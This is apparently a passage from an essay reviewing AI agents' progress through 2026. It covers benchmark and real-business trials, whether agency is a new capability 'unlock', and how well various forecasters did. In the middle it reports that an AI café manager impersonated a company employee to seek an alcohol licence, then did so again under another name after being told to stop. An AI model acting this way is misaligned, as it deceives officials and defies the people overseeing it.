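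Agents can complete long projects when a computer can easily check the work. They write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat. A bad decision seldom ruins the project because a later test exposes it. Redwood Research estimated that by March 2026, the time horizon for such tasks that needed few new ideas was between a month and several years at 50% reliability. At 90% reliability it was probably much shorter.

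The same agents did far worse at improving a piece of AI research that people had already optimised. They made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them, so they spent most of their time on small adjustments. Redwood Research found that taste and judgement were improving much more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks.

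### How AI has done at running a business

Most work is harder to check than software. Wiblin reviewed several attempts to measure how AI copes with it, as of early July 2026.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GDPval: well-defined tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| AA-Briefcase: a month of work with thousands of messy files | Fable 5 completed everything in about 3% of tasks |
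| Vending-Bench 2: a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 | Models made about $10,000; the designers think a good human player would make over $60,000 |
| A real café in Stockholm | Bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| A real shop in San Francisco | Bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |

The café's AI manager, Mona, supervised two baristas and ordered most of the food and coffee on time. It also bought 120 eggs, although the café could not cook them, and made up a floor plan for its application to the police. It impersonated an employee of the company running the experiment to try to get an alcohol licence, and when told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The San Francisco shop's manager handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term strategic planning.

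Losing money is weak evidence on its own, because most new cafés run by people also fail, and rent accounted for most of the shop's losses. These results also predate GPT-6 Astra. On Vending-Bench 2, the typical final balance had risen tenfold in a year, and some newer models scored lower only because their developers had trained them not to use the ruthless tactics that win the game.

The GDPval result needs caution for the opposite reason. AI graded the recent answers, whereas people graded the original ones. GDPval's tasks are also separate pieces of work with clear instructions, while most jobs involve deciding what needs doing as well. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) uses GDPval to show why complex benchmarks are a flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

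Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Wiblin agrees that there is a gap but does not think anyone can yet tell whether it is growing. That would require comparing improvement at running a café with improvement at writing code, and nobody has a common scale for the two. The tests he reviewed show the gap clearly, but they are too few and too varied to show how it is changing.

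### Is agency the fourth unlock?

Whether this evidence fully supports Erdil's prediction depends on how he defined agency. He described it as executive function, the ability to adapt a plan when circumstances change, and reasonable competence at simple tasks. He regarded coherence over long periods as a separate competence, and suggested that long-context performance might arrive before agency. Agents that build software for months but order eggs they can't cook fit this distinction fairly well. He was right about the number of unlocks either way, and if the new ability is mainly coherence, he was also right that the next one would not be agency.

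Other people would say that months of independent work count as agency, even if the work has flaws. The fairest test is to apply the standard that the catalog used for reasoning. Besiroglu counted reasoning as an unlock in April 2025, when models were good at well-defined problems but, as he told Patel, still poor at inventing useful concepts or judging which directions were worth exploring. Agents in 2026 had much the same strengths and weaknesses, so by the same standard the catalog should now include agency.

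A stricter forecaster could also require that an ability work in messy conditions. Besiroglu did this when he said that long-term action "not just in specific software environments" would change his mind. By that standard, agency had not arrived by mid-2026, but reasoning had not arrived by April 2025 either. Reasoning would date from 2026 at the earliest, when AI began solving famous open problems. A consistent catalog therefore has either four unlocks by the end of 2025, or two by then and a third in 2026.

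Agency may also not be a separate ability. Wiblin knew of no progress before December 2025 on the supposed obstacles to it, such as continual learning (learning on the job). His best explanation was that more data, computation and reinforcement learning had made each step in a long chain more reliable, until delegating a whole task saved time. If so, December 2025 is when a gradual improvement became useful to programmers, and users who can tolerate fewer errors would date the same unlock later.

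### How much compute separated agency from reasoning?

If agency counts as an unlock and dates from Opus 4.5, it came 14 months after o1-preview. Anthropic has not published the model's training compute, so the best available measure is again the largest known training run at each date. That was Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP) when o1-preview came out and Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) when Opus 4.5 did, a gap of one order of magnitude. By the same measure, the earlier gaps were 3.1, 2.2 and 2.2 orders of magnitude. The first of these starts from the largest known run when AlexNet came out, which had used about three times AlexNet's compute.

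Other methods also give much less than three orders of magnitude. If compute grows fivefold a year, it increases by 0.8 orders of magnitude in 14 months. Dating the agency unlock to GPT-6 Astra, two years after o1-preview, raises the increase to 1.4 orders. Claude Mythos, at an estimated 10²⁷ FLOP, would be 1.3 orders above Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

Wiblin reports a rumour that Mythos has about 5 times as many parameters as Anthropic's previous Opus models. That would mean 5 times as much training compute if Anthropic used the same amount of text, or 25 times as much if it increased the text in proportion. But programmers were relying on agents months before Mythos appeared, so this extra compute can't explain why agents became useful.

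An unlock after one order of magnitude is only weak evidence against a rate of one per three orders of magnitude. If unlocks arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within one order of the last is 28%. If they arrive at random once every three years on average, the chance of another within 14 months is 32%. The early arrival is stronger evidence against the view that a steady process produces unlocks, because the even spacing of the first three pointed to late 2028 for the fourth.

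Adding agency also changes the averages very little. There were four unlocks between AlexNet and Opus 4.5, or one every 3.3 years, the same rate as Barnett's three in ten years. Measured by the compute used in the largest known training run, the average gap falls from 2.5 orders of magnitude to 2.1. The averages by year and by compute both cover a period that ends just as an unlock occurs, so they slightly overstate the rate.

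It is no clearer than before how many unlocks are still missing. In 2026 Redwood Research named taste and judgement as major obstacles, and Wiblin suggested creativity and learning efficiently in unfamiliar situations. None of these was on Besiroglu's 2025 list. This fits Erdil's argument that people notice some weaknesses only after AI overcomes others, which has held up better than his guess about agency. But his argument is hard to disprove, because someone can nearly always name another weakness.

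### Did other methods do better?

Forecasters using other methods mostly expected too little progress.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, in Todd's review | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Todd | Models score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
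| Redwood Research | Time horizons about 4 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks | About 20 times longer |
| AI Futures Project | Less than a 4% chance that AI is speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026 | About 1.7-fold, as the group interprets METR's estimate for Anthropic |

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, and the general public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

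*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence by a member of METR's staff, revisits predictions made on 14 January 2026. By February, the ones about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

The AI Futures Project, which uses a detailed model of how AI speeds up AI research, changed its forecasts several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update moved the group's dates only slightly earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers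 and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Several simple extrapolations also gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But some of these use the same estimate or Anthropic's own reports of how much AI helps its staff, so they are not independent. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates will be too early.

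Erdil's prediction came true and these forecasts did not, but that doesn't show that counting unlocks worked better. He allowed almost five years for a loosely defined event, while the AI Futures Project gave a probability for a particular number in a particular month, which could turn out wrong within three months. Nor could anyone have predicted $100 billion in revenue or 94% on FrontierMath from the number of unlocks.

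### Have the three changed their minds?

Erdil's own timelines had been getting shorter for years. Before he knew much about AI, he might have said that economic growth of 30% a year was about 200 years away. His median estimate for AI that could do any remote job was 40 years away in November 2023 and about 30 in March 2025. Barnett asked whether Erdil should move to a much earlier date at once instead of in small steps. Erdil replied that he had not changed his mind often enough to suspect a bias.

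Many other forecasters had the same experience in 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks 15 forecasts, including those of Erdil and Besiroglu. Most of the forecasters who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, but everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. If forecasters can predict which way new evidence will move their dates, they should move them before it arrives.

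None of the three speakers appears to have published a new date in 2026. After they founded Mechanize, The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reported that Barnett expected AI to be able to do any computer-based job in 10 to 20 years, and Besiroglu and Erdil in 20 to 30. Their company now sells AI developers simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning, where a model is graded on tasks such as building a feature or fixing a program. Mechanize says its current focus is automating software engineering and its long-term goal is automating all valuable work. The founders therefore expect training on graded tasks to eventually lead to general agency, but so far they are concentrating on the field where agents already do best.

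The end of 2027 will provide a first test of the longer dates. The midpoint of the AI Futures Project's range is a 50% chance that AI will automate all white-collar work before 2028. Erdil gave AI about a 15% chance of matching the human brain by 2030, so 5% is a reasonable guess at the chance he would give to automation before 2028. If the automation happens in time, someone who had found the two views equally plausible should raise their confidence in the project's view from 50% to 91%. If it doesn't, they should raise their confidence in Erdil's view only to 66%, because the project also gives about even odds that 2028 will begin without it.
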